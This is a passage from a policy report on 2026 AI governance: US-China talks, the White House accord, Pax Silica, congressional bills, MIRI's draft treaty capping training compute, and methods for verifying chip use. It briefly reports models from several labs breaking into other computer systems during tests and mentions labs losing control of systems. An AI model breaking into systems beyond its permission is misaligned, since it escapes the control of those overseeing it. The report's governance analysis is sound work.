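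The controls could still help bring about an agreement, because Washington could offer to sell China more chips in return for limits on training and access for inspectors. The November rule also requires suppliers and data centres to record who uses large amounts of computing power, and an agreement could build on those records. But Beijing regards the controls as economic coercion, and it has seen Washington change them repeatedly for reasons unrelated to China's conduct. It would have little reason to accept inspectors in exchange for chips if Washington might cut off the supply in the next trade dispute.

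## What governments and firms agreed about AI in 2026

The United States imposed its chip controls without China's consent, but in 2026 the two governments began to negotiate about AI itself. That year, ten governments also signed a declaration on AI supply chains, and six American companies promised the White House tighter checks on their models. None of these arrangements limits how much compute anyone may use. But they involve many of the governments and firms that a limit would have to bind, so they give some idea of what those parties are willing to promise.

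### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the US had held a first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Before the summit that week, the US had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made setting up the channel his priority.

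President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) both include a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents.

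The American and Chinese lists differ slightly. The American list, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), includes an agreement between the leaders to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese list omits this and calls it AI. The Americans expected the next exchange by November 2026, while the Chinese expected it in November 2026. Such differences matter little in a list of intentions, but a limit on training runs would need a single agreed text.

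Neither government committed to much. Stan points out that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. The word could cover a model that breaks into a foreign company's network during a test, a bank robbery that criminals carry out with a Chinese model, or a laboratory losing control of its own system. The lists set no deadline for reporting and do not require a government to report its own failures, so a government that kept silent would break no promise. They also name nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for violations.

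A warning channel may not need much enforcement, because both governments want to hear about a fault in the other's systems before it hurts them. Getting the other government to answer can be harder. In February 2023, the Chinese government declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would help in practice, because two governments that measure a model's abilities in different ways will struggle to agree on which models are dangerous.

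### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

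The two leaders did not put this understanding in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention military decisions or a session of the AI dialogue, and neither government seems to have announced that the exchange promised for November took place.

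Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more, but its terms are much vaguer. Nobody has said which operations count as major. The word "involved" covers both an officer who approves a machine's list of targets after a few seconds and one who spends an hour questioning it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

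Compliance would be hard to check even with better definitions. Outside observers can photograph a missile launcher by satellite, but they cannot see whether the person who ordered the launch made the decision or merely confirmed it. To find out, an inspector would need access to command systems that no army would open to a rival.

Both armies have some reason to keep this promise anyway, since neither wants weapons that start a war by mistake. They would be tempted to break it in a crisis, when a few minutes' advantage might matter. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Liao supports the understanding but warns that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI.

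### America's lead as a reason to refuse

Trump opposed any slowdown when he announced the September agreements. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year and perhaps 18 months. He also did not want to open American work to China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

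Trump sounded different a day after meeting Xi. He told reporters in Washington that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent maintained that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

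Trump's reluctance to share follows from his belief that the United States is ahead. If American laboratories are a year ahead, Chinese inspectors would learn more in California than American inspectors would learn in China, which is the obstacle Coe and Vaynman describe. His refusal to slow AI development is easier to dispute. A leading country has the most to offer in a negotiation and can expect the best terms. In 1921 the United States could outbuild every other naval power, and used that position to obtain a treaty that preserved its advantage over Japan. A lead also does not protect a country from accidents with its own models.

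Beijing may not accept that it is so far behind. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington sought the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Some of Xi's warmth towards Trump in Shenzhen may have had more to do with chips than with safety. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes it as an attempt to slow further American export controls.

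### Ten governments and the AI supply chain

The United States has gone further with its partners. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group that cooperates on the minerals, chips, factories and energy that AI depends on. By June 2026 the group included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

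Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories set out a common understanding of two things they want to protect. The first is sensitive technology, which includes any goods, software or knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile party a meaningful military advantage. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. They also resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, on subjects ranging from AI adoption to supply chain security.

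The State Department called the result a working partnership with a common baseline, according to The Tribune's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*. The baseline is weak on enforcement. The signatories reaffirmed that they would cooperate on enforcing their "respective policies", so each still applies its own law. They agreed on no list of controlled goods, no inspections and no penalties. A signatory that let smugglers ship AI chips through its ports would therefore not have broken any specific commitment.

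The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign, although their companies ASML and TSMC would be the hardest suppliers to replace. Singapore signed, but the US government evidently did not regard a signature as a substitute for licences. A day later, the Commerce Department announced its new rule on AI chips, which treats Singapore as a place with a high risk of diversion.

The State Department's proposed Silicon Highway system might eventually produce evidence. Beginning in Panama, it would verify shipments cryptographically and compare cargo manifests with customs and shipping records, which could expose false labels like those smugglers used in the Texas case. The department offered up to $50 million for the work, but by 17 November reporters had not been able to identify a company that had won it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The department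 had also announced a separate $250 million fund in March, but reporters could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or officials had spent.

Critics quoted by Bean call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but Bean still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. Pax Silica could help a future computing agreement if its members turned their shared definitions into common export rules, because a ban on selling chips to non-parties would need the suppliers to act together.

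China objects to the whole project. In Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), two Chinese journalists call the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the supply chain in the name of security. At a conference in Shanghai in July, China formed its own AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. It has good reason to prefer rules it helped to write, because the existing American ones are designed to keep chips away from it. But if each power gathers its own partners, a developer that one group refuses to supply may find a host country in the other.

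### Six companies at the White House

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who resigned in November. The list includes no one from Microsoft or Amazon, which rent out much of the world's computing power.

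The accord describes four layers of control for any company that trains or deploys the most advanced models. Staff should monitor whether a model behaves as intended and what it can do, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They should also make sure it does not break into other computer systems, as models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently done during tests. A separate internal team should confirm that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should assess them again. An independent committee of the company's directors should receive the reports from all three and see that the company fixes any problems.

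This design is sensible on paper and resembles one used for banks, but banking supervisors can demand to see the results and punish a bank that ignores them. Under the accord, the evidence goes to the company's own board. Board members may want to act on a bad report, but they also answer to shareholders who want the next model released before a competitor's.

The accord's wording is weaker than its design. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). CFIUS can impose conditions on foreign investments that threaten national security, and by law those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The companies in the accord wrote only that "we believe each company should" adopt the four layers. The negotiator says any government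 lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", since nobody could show that a company had violated a sentence worded that way. The word "will" appears only once, where the companies promise to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The negotiator's more important complaint is that it leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. A company would risk embarrassment if it neglected the four layers, but might fall behind if it followed them more carefully than its competitors did.

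### Could the Federal Trade Commission act?

A broken promise can have legal consequences even when no contract exists. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. If a company falsely told the public that an outside auditor had checked its models, the FTC could argue that the company had misled its customers. The agency has used this reasoning against companies that ignored their own privacy policies. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 order that had settled such a case.

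The accord gives the FTC little basis for a case, because a company that declares what it believes firms should do has not claimed to do those things itself. The agency would have a better case over a specific claim in a company's own safety policy or advertising, but it would also need to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions. A first offence would usually lead to an order to stop, and the company would be fined only if it disobeyed. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was for disobeying such an order. This kind of enforcement also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, so that they cannot be accused of breaking them.

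The FTC would also be of limited use in enforcing an international agreement, because it protects American consumers and decides for itself which cases to bring. China could not ask it to investigate Anthropic and would have no reason to rely on it.

The US government has stronger means of checking models, but it has not linked them to the accord. Under agreements announced in May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test some companies' models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most capable models but declined to publish it, the Center for American Progress notes. The June order to Anthropic showed that officials can force a company to withdraw a model within days. The government could use these powers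 together to punish a company that abandoned its safety controls. But because it has published no rule linking them to the accord, companies cannot know what would trigger a response, and other countries cannot tell whether the government should have responded.

### Proposals to slow the pace

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" this development, but it did not propose a limit or a penalty.

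Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the call. The prisoner's dilemma would predict their position. A company that is willing to slow down alongside its competitors cannot risk doing it alone, and a law could bind them all at once.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out what such a law might contain. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and allow testing by outside evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

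This plan includes the enforcement measures that the accord lacks. Evaluators on site would gather evidence, and a government with the power to stop a run could act before any harm occurred. A waiting period is also easier to check than most AI rules because it concerns a date and a named model, though an evaluator would have to watch how the company used the model internally.

The obvious objection is that Chinese laboratories would not have to wait. If Trump is right that the United States leads by 12 to 18 months, and each wait delays an American laboratory by its full length, waits of 90 days would use up the lead after four to six generations of models, and waits of 60 days after six to nine. The real loss would probably be smaller, since a laboratory could keep working with its older models during each wait. On these figures, the United States could adopt the rule alone for a while,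 but would want China to adopt a similar one before the lead ran out.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped its own regulation to serve its interests. The criticism is partly fair, because risk assessments and resident evaluators are a smaller burden for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars than for a new competitor. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would burden the leading company most, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. DuPont also had selfish reasons for supporting limits on CFCs, and the limits still worked.

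### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain would start with principles shared by many countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

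The G20 has the right members for this, since it includes the United States and China. But it works by consensus and has no inspectors, court or permanent staff, and Stan reports that Washington has already asked it not to govern AI. Disclosure is probably the most promising part of the Compact, because the United States and China have accepted a bilateral channel for incidents and might agree to widen it. Independent checks would be harder to secure, because members would have to agree on who appoints the inspectors and what they may see, and the Trump administration rejects any international control.

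Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British law on AI, although a parliamentary committee called for such a law in September. A principle agreed at a summit places no duty on a company until a legislature acts. If the principles came first, Britain would also be asking other governments to accept independent checks that it had not yet imposed at home.

### Bills that would give the promises legal force

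Congress could impose the missing duties on American companies. By 4 December its members had made three major proposals, none of which has become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how much a company would have to do before the regulator intervened.

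Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to judge each danger as it arose. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The company would have a strong reason to cooperate, since it would earn nothing from the model until the regulator was satisfied. But intervening at release is late, because by then the company has finished training the model and may already be using it to develop the next one.

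The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, comes closest to Amodei's plan. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast model capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Victims can enforce liability themselves by going to court, even if the regulator is short of staff or unwilling to act. Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them.

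Some members of Congress want to go further. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. The administration is moving in the other direction, and a president could veto any of these bills.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. California adopted one in 2025 that applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about three times what 10,000 H100s would perform in 100 days at 40 per cent of top speed. The largest of these developers must publish their safety plans and follow them, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

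A federal regulator would give the United States a way to hold its own companies to an international limit, which it could offer in negotiations. China already has extensive powers over its firms. Each government would still have to convince the other that it was using its powers, and a law that took effect slowly would make this harder. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If training compute kept doubling every six months, the largest training runs would by then be eight times their present size.

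## Proposed treaties to limit AI training

None of the promises that governments and firms made in 2026 caps the compute a developer may use, but several researchers have proposed treaties that would. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They believe that artificial superintelligence, an AI better than humans at every mental task, would threaten human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's methods. Their draft would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

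### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Under the draft treaty, parties would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP. A developer planning a run between those limits would have to submit its code, open its data to supervised inspection and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began, so either government could stop such a run anywhere in the coalition. The commentary printed with the draft contradicts the article's approval requirement, because it describes these runs as requiring only a report.

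By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. They had released many of these for anyone to download, so nobody could recall them. The draft would let people keep using existing models but cap further training of them at 10^23 FLOP.

Within 120 days, each party would also have to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Scher and colleagues derive the 16-chip threshold from the training limits. They assume that chips do 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, which gives each H100 about 10^15 useful operations per second. Sixteen H100s would then reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

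Limits on compute weaken as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission, would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods, alternatives to machine learning, training across scattered small clusters, and faster AI chips. A technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned work.

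The research clause is meant to keep competition from shifting from hardware to software, as naval rivalry shifted to cruisers after the naval powers capped battleships. It would be the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because a researcher can work on a new method without a data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could track researchers instead, since the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop an alternative to present methods. An American ban on publication might also fail in court. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy rules violate the right to free speech.

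In their draft, Scher and colleagues saw little need to restrict the use of existing models, which in August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much. They added that if models could automate much of AI development, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training, which would take more invasive measures. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that a leading AI company says this automation is already under way. A treaty that froze training today but allowed existing models to be used for AI research would not achieve what its drafters wanted.

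### Two governments in charge

An executive council would run the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other parties could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

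A state that suspected a breach would first ask the accused state to explain within five days. If unsatisfied, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection. The accused would have to open the site within 24 hours, and each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. However, the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so its founders, the United States and China, could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a three-quarters majority can block an inspection. The consensus rule would also prevent the council from finding either country in breach. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to watch each other with their own intelligence services, which would help detect breaches but would not give inspectors access to a site.

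Other countries would give up a great deal to the two founders, the United States and China. Inspectors could not take data away from a training site, but the technical body would have to tell both founders everything it learned. A South Korean or French developer might reasonably fear that its methods would reach its largest competitors. Scher and colleagues answer that a small council can act quickly and that the arrangement reflects which countries hold power in AI. They also accept that other powerful states will join only if it suits them, and leave the council's eventual membership to negotiation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also privileged its five nuclear powers, and almost every country joined. But countries without nuclear weapons kept a vote on amendments, and the treaty did not give two rivals access to all their industrial secrets.

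The agreement would have no end date. A party could leave on 12 months' notice if it judged that its supreme interests were at stake, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that had decided to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply with that requirement. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their permission. These measures would discourage withdrawal from the start, but they would also let one government damage the other's economy during an unrelated crisis, which is a strong reason to refuse them.

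Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties. MIRI argues that existing stocks outside the agreement would shrink as chips wore out and became obsolete. This depends on China joining, because China is building its own chip industry. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors. The draft suggests a similar arrangement.

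### Limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

Three other proposals from 2025 set higher limits: *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these thresholds with MIRI's. The last column of the table uses MIRI's assumption about the speed of an H100.

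| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring from (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 10^22 | About 120 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None stated | About 1,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | About 120,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | About 120,000 |

MIRI's limit would have forbidden the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the other three proposals would have allowed it. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's AI law begins to apply, would break both MIRI's limit and that of Al Ramiah and colleagues. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would each permit it with a licence.

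The gap between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP is a factor of a thousand, or about five years of growth if training compute doubles every six months. At the rate MIRI cites, better software would make up the same factor in a little over six years. Without a ban on research, a country that kept to 10^24 FLOP would by then have models as capable as 10^27 FLOP could produce today. Choosing the lower limit therefore delays such models by a few years, and after that the outcome depends on whether the parties keep lowering the limit or manage to slow research.

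Miotti and Aguirre also cap computing speed. Miotti's cap is 10^19 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's is ten times higher. A developer at Miotti's cap would need more than three years to reach the 10^27 FLOP total that both proposals allow, so the speed cap would normally limit training long before the total cap did. At Aguirre's cap, the same run would take less than four months, so Aguirre's proposal would permit much larger models in practice.

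A low limit leaves a wider margin of safety but is harder to enforce, since 120 chips are far easier to hide than 120,000. It also forbids more harmless work. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from its training compute, and Scher and colleagues describe their own numbers as guesses.

### Declaring training runs instead of capping them

A less demanding agreement would let each country train any model it liked, as long as it declared its largest runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. The US-Chinese scheme in War on the Rocks works this way. It would give both governments warning, so neither would have to fear a sudden advance by the other or rush to expand its own programme because of a rumour.

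The follower in a race gains more from such warnings than the leader does, because it learns that a very large run is coming while it still has time to speed up its own work or negotiate. The leader gives up surprise. If it expects its lead to become permanent, it has little reason to sign, since a warning makes that lead less secure. If it expects its rival to catch up within a year or two anyway, secrecy is worth less to it, and it may care more about preventing the rival from panicking.

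Under the MIRI draft's cap, existing models would stay in use, so the country with the best ones would keep its advantage for as long as the treaty lasted. The Washington naval treaty similarly preserved an American lead over Japan. A follower would therefore want something in return for accepting a cap, such as chips or the use of the leader's models. With warnings, it is the leader that would want compensation, and China could offer a steady supply of rare earths, which it has already used as leverage over American chip controls.

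The naval powers also notified one another when they began building a battleship, which took about three years. A training run lasts months, so a notice sent on the first day would give a rival much less time to respond. To be useful, the duty to notify would have to start earlier, when a developer ordered the chips or reserved the data centre.

Scher and colleagues treat advance notice as an early step towards a cap. The two presidents would first issue a joint declaration. Their governments would then announce major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and on the location and capacity of their data centres. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more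 transparent to each other. A duty to declare training runs would go further, because it would require governments to reveal specific information.

Another approach is to limit how AI is used without limiting training. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals of this kind in September. Both had taken part in an AI dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, and called for a military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human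 control", so that the two armies could not use the same words for very different degrees of automation. Unlike a cap on training, such rules would not require either country to give up any capability, but a breach might become visible only once an attack had begun. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### What countries would get for joining

MIRI's proposed treaty would reward countries for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical advice and help them pay for monitoring. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers countries benefits in return for accepting limits.

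MIRI also proposes that parties ban imports of AI services from countries that don't join. Otherwise, companies in those countries could avoid the cost of safety measures and inspections and undercut competitors inside the agreement. The Montreal Protocol has a similar ban on trade in CFCs with non-parties. The threat of a ban would be fairly believable because AI companies inside the agreement would want their governments to carry it out, although their customers would lose access to cheaper or better services.

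Some of the rewards would go to people and firms. Governments could buy chips from their owners, or subsidise electricity for owners who moved their chips to monitored sites. They could also pay AI researchers to do safer work. The International Science and Technology Center set a precedent in 1994 by giving former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills abroad. An AI version would cost far more per person because the leading companies pay such high salaries.

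The main weakness of these offers is that the coalition could withdraw them. A country that gave up its own chips for supervised access would depend on American and Chinese goodwill for as long as the agreement lasted. Iran lost most of the trade it expected under the 2015 agreement when the United States left, and the US government has changed its rules on which chips China may buy several times. A country would be better protected if it received the benefit early, or if the coalition could not easily take it back.

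The Center for American Progress proposes that the United States and China publish their research on keeping AI under human control. It argues that the United States might gain even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the American work to make their own models safer. Such an exchange would need almost no enforcement. However, a country that shares its research unconditionally cannot also offer it in exchange for the other's restraint.

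### Would Washington and Beijing accept a cap?

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no government had the political will for their treaty. The American position was still hostile on 8 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is the real objection, a Chinese commitment that Americans could verify would answer it. But President Trump has given a different reason, that the United States is ahead, which better verification would not address.

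China has also stated conditions. Before the September talks, a post by its state broadcaster, CCTV, called for distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition. A compute cap cannot separate the two, because the same large training run may produce both a profitable product and a dangerous ability. The post also said that the United States must first show that its rules work against its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks this condition is mostly met, since Washington has already delayed the release of American models while leaving Chinese open models alone. But the American framework is secret, so Beijing cannot judge how strict it is.

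MIRI replies that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. This would change governments' strategic incentives as well as the politics, because a government has little to gain from winning a race that may kill its own citizens. Suppose that building superintelligence first has a 90 per cent chance of bringing victory and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the rival also holds back, restraint is the better choice as long as the catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as the victory would be good, as human extinction surely would be.

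The argument is weaker if a government expects its rival to go ahead regardless, because its own restraint would leave most of the danger in place. Leaders may also think the risk is much lower than 10 per cent. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers from top AI conferences put the chance of an outcome at least as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more, so most put it lower. A treaty as strict as MIRI's probably needs leaders on both sides to share the belief behind it. If they did, they would have less reason to cheat and the treaty would be easier to enforce.

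Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither China nor the United States has an institution that combines the skill to test models with authority over national security, industry and diplomacy. According to Baptista and Chen, China has at least put AI under its foreign ministry's arms control department, while several US agencies share responsibility for it. This problem is easier to fix than mistrust, but it would delay any agreement, even if both governments wanted one.

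### Regulators who answer to politicians

*A Narrow Path* proposes halting the most advanced AI development for 20 years, and would rely on national regulators independent enough of politicians to stop training runs and even dissolve companies. China has no such regulators. In November 2020 the authorities halted the finance company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. Leaders who can get regulators to act this suddenly can also get them to ignore treaty violations.

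Local governments are another weak point, because their officials want the growth and prestige that a successful AI company brings. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The illegal CFC-11 emissions came mostly from around the same two provinces.

Independence may matter less than this objection implies. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese regulators who answer to the Communist Party. In the CFC-11 case, foreign scientists supplied the evidence and China's central government then enforced the law. The MIRI draft would likewise put foreign inspectors on site. The United States is not a clear model of independence either, as the June order to Anthropic showed.

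None of this helps if the central government itself decides to cheat, because it could order its regulators to hide the breach. China would have more reason to cheat once it could make enough advanced chips at home, since losing foreign supplies would no longer hurt it much. Independent regulators might resist such an order in some countries, but in China the other parties would need evidence that did not come from the government.

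### The benefits a cap would delay

A cap would also deprive people of the benefits of better models. The MIRI draft would reduce this loss by keeping existing models in use, allowing chip production to continue under monitoring and making exceptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But it would normally forbid training a large general-purpose model, even one that might be better at medical research than any specialised model. Its ban on designing more efficient chips would keep AI services more expensive than they need to be.

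Some researchers think a pause of a few years would be enough, because developers could use AI to do the necessary safety research quickly. Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones may not be safe to rely on. But a short pause would be much less burdensome, and governments might agree to it sooner because the terms would not bind them for decades.

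Scher and colleagues defend the sacrifices a cap would require by pointing out that no government would accept a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in nuclear safety or any similar field. But the value of a cap depends on how much it reduces the risk. If it lowered the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, most people would probably accept a long delay in new medicines and cheaper services. If secret projects continued and the risk fell only to 9 per cent, the world would make nearly the same sacrifices for a small fraction of the protection.

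## Checking compliance and finding hidden computing

How much a cap on training would reduce the danger depends on whether monitors could catch a country that kept training in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the monitors' work into three tasks: tracking new chips, watching how declared chips are used, and finding hidden chips. They ask whether each task would still be possible if the limit were so low that a small cluster could exceed it. They expect tracking and watching to still work fairly well, because monitors would already know about each chip. Finding hidden clusters would become much harder, and monitors who could not find them would see only the computing that countries chose to declare.

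### Following new chips from the factory

Monitors would start at the plants that make AI chips, because there are few of them. They would register each new chip, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it reached a declared data centre. Parties would ship chips only to declared data centres and would halt production at any plant the monitors could not track. Monitors could also check the number of registered chips against memory sales. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, so sales by the three companies that make it would indicate roughly how many finished chips to expect.

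After a chip is installed, monitors could check its location over the internet. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. But MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods warns that a well-equipped attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and let another machine answer in its place.

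Inspectors could also visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, which would take almost no new technology. They would have to test some machines to rule out dummies like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

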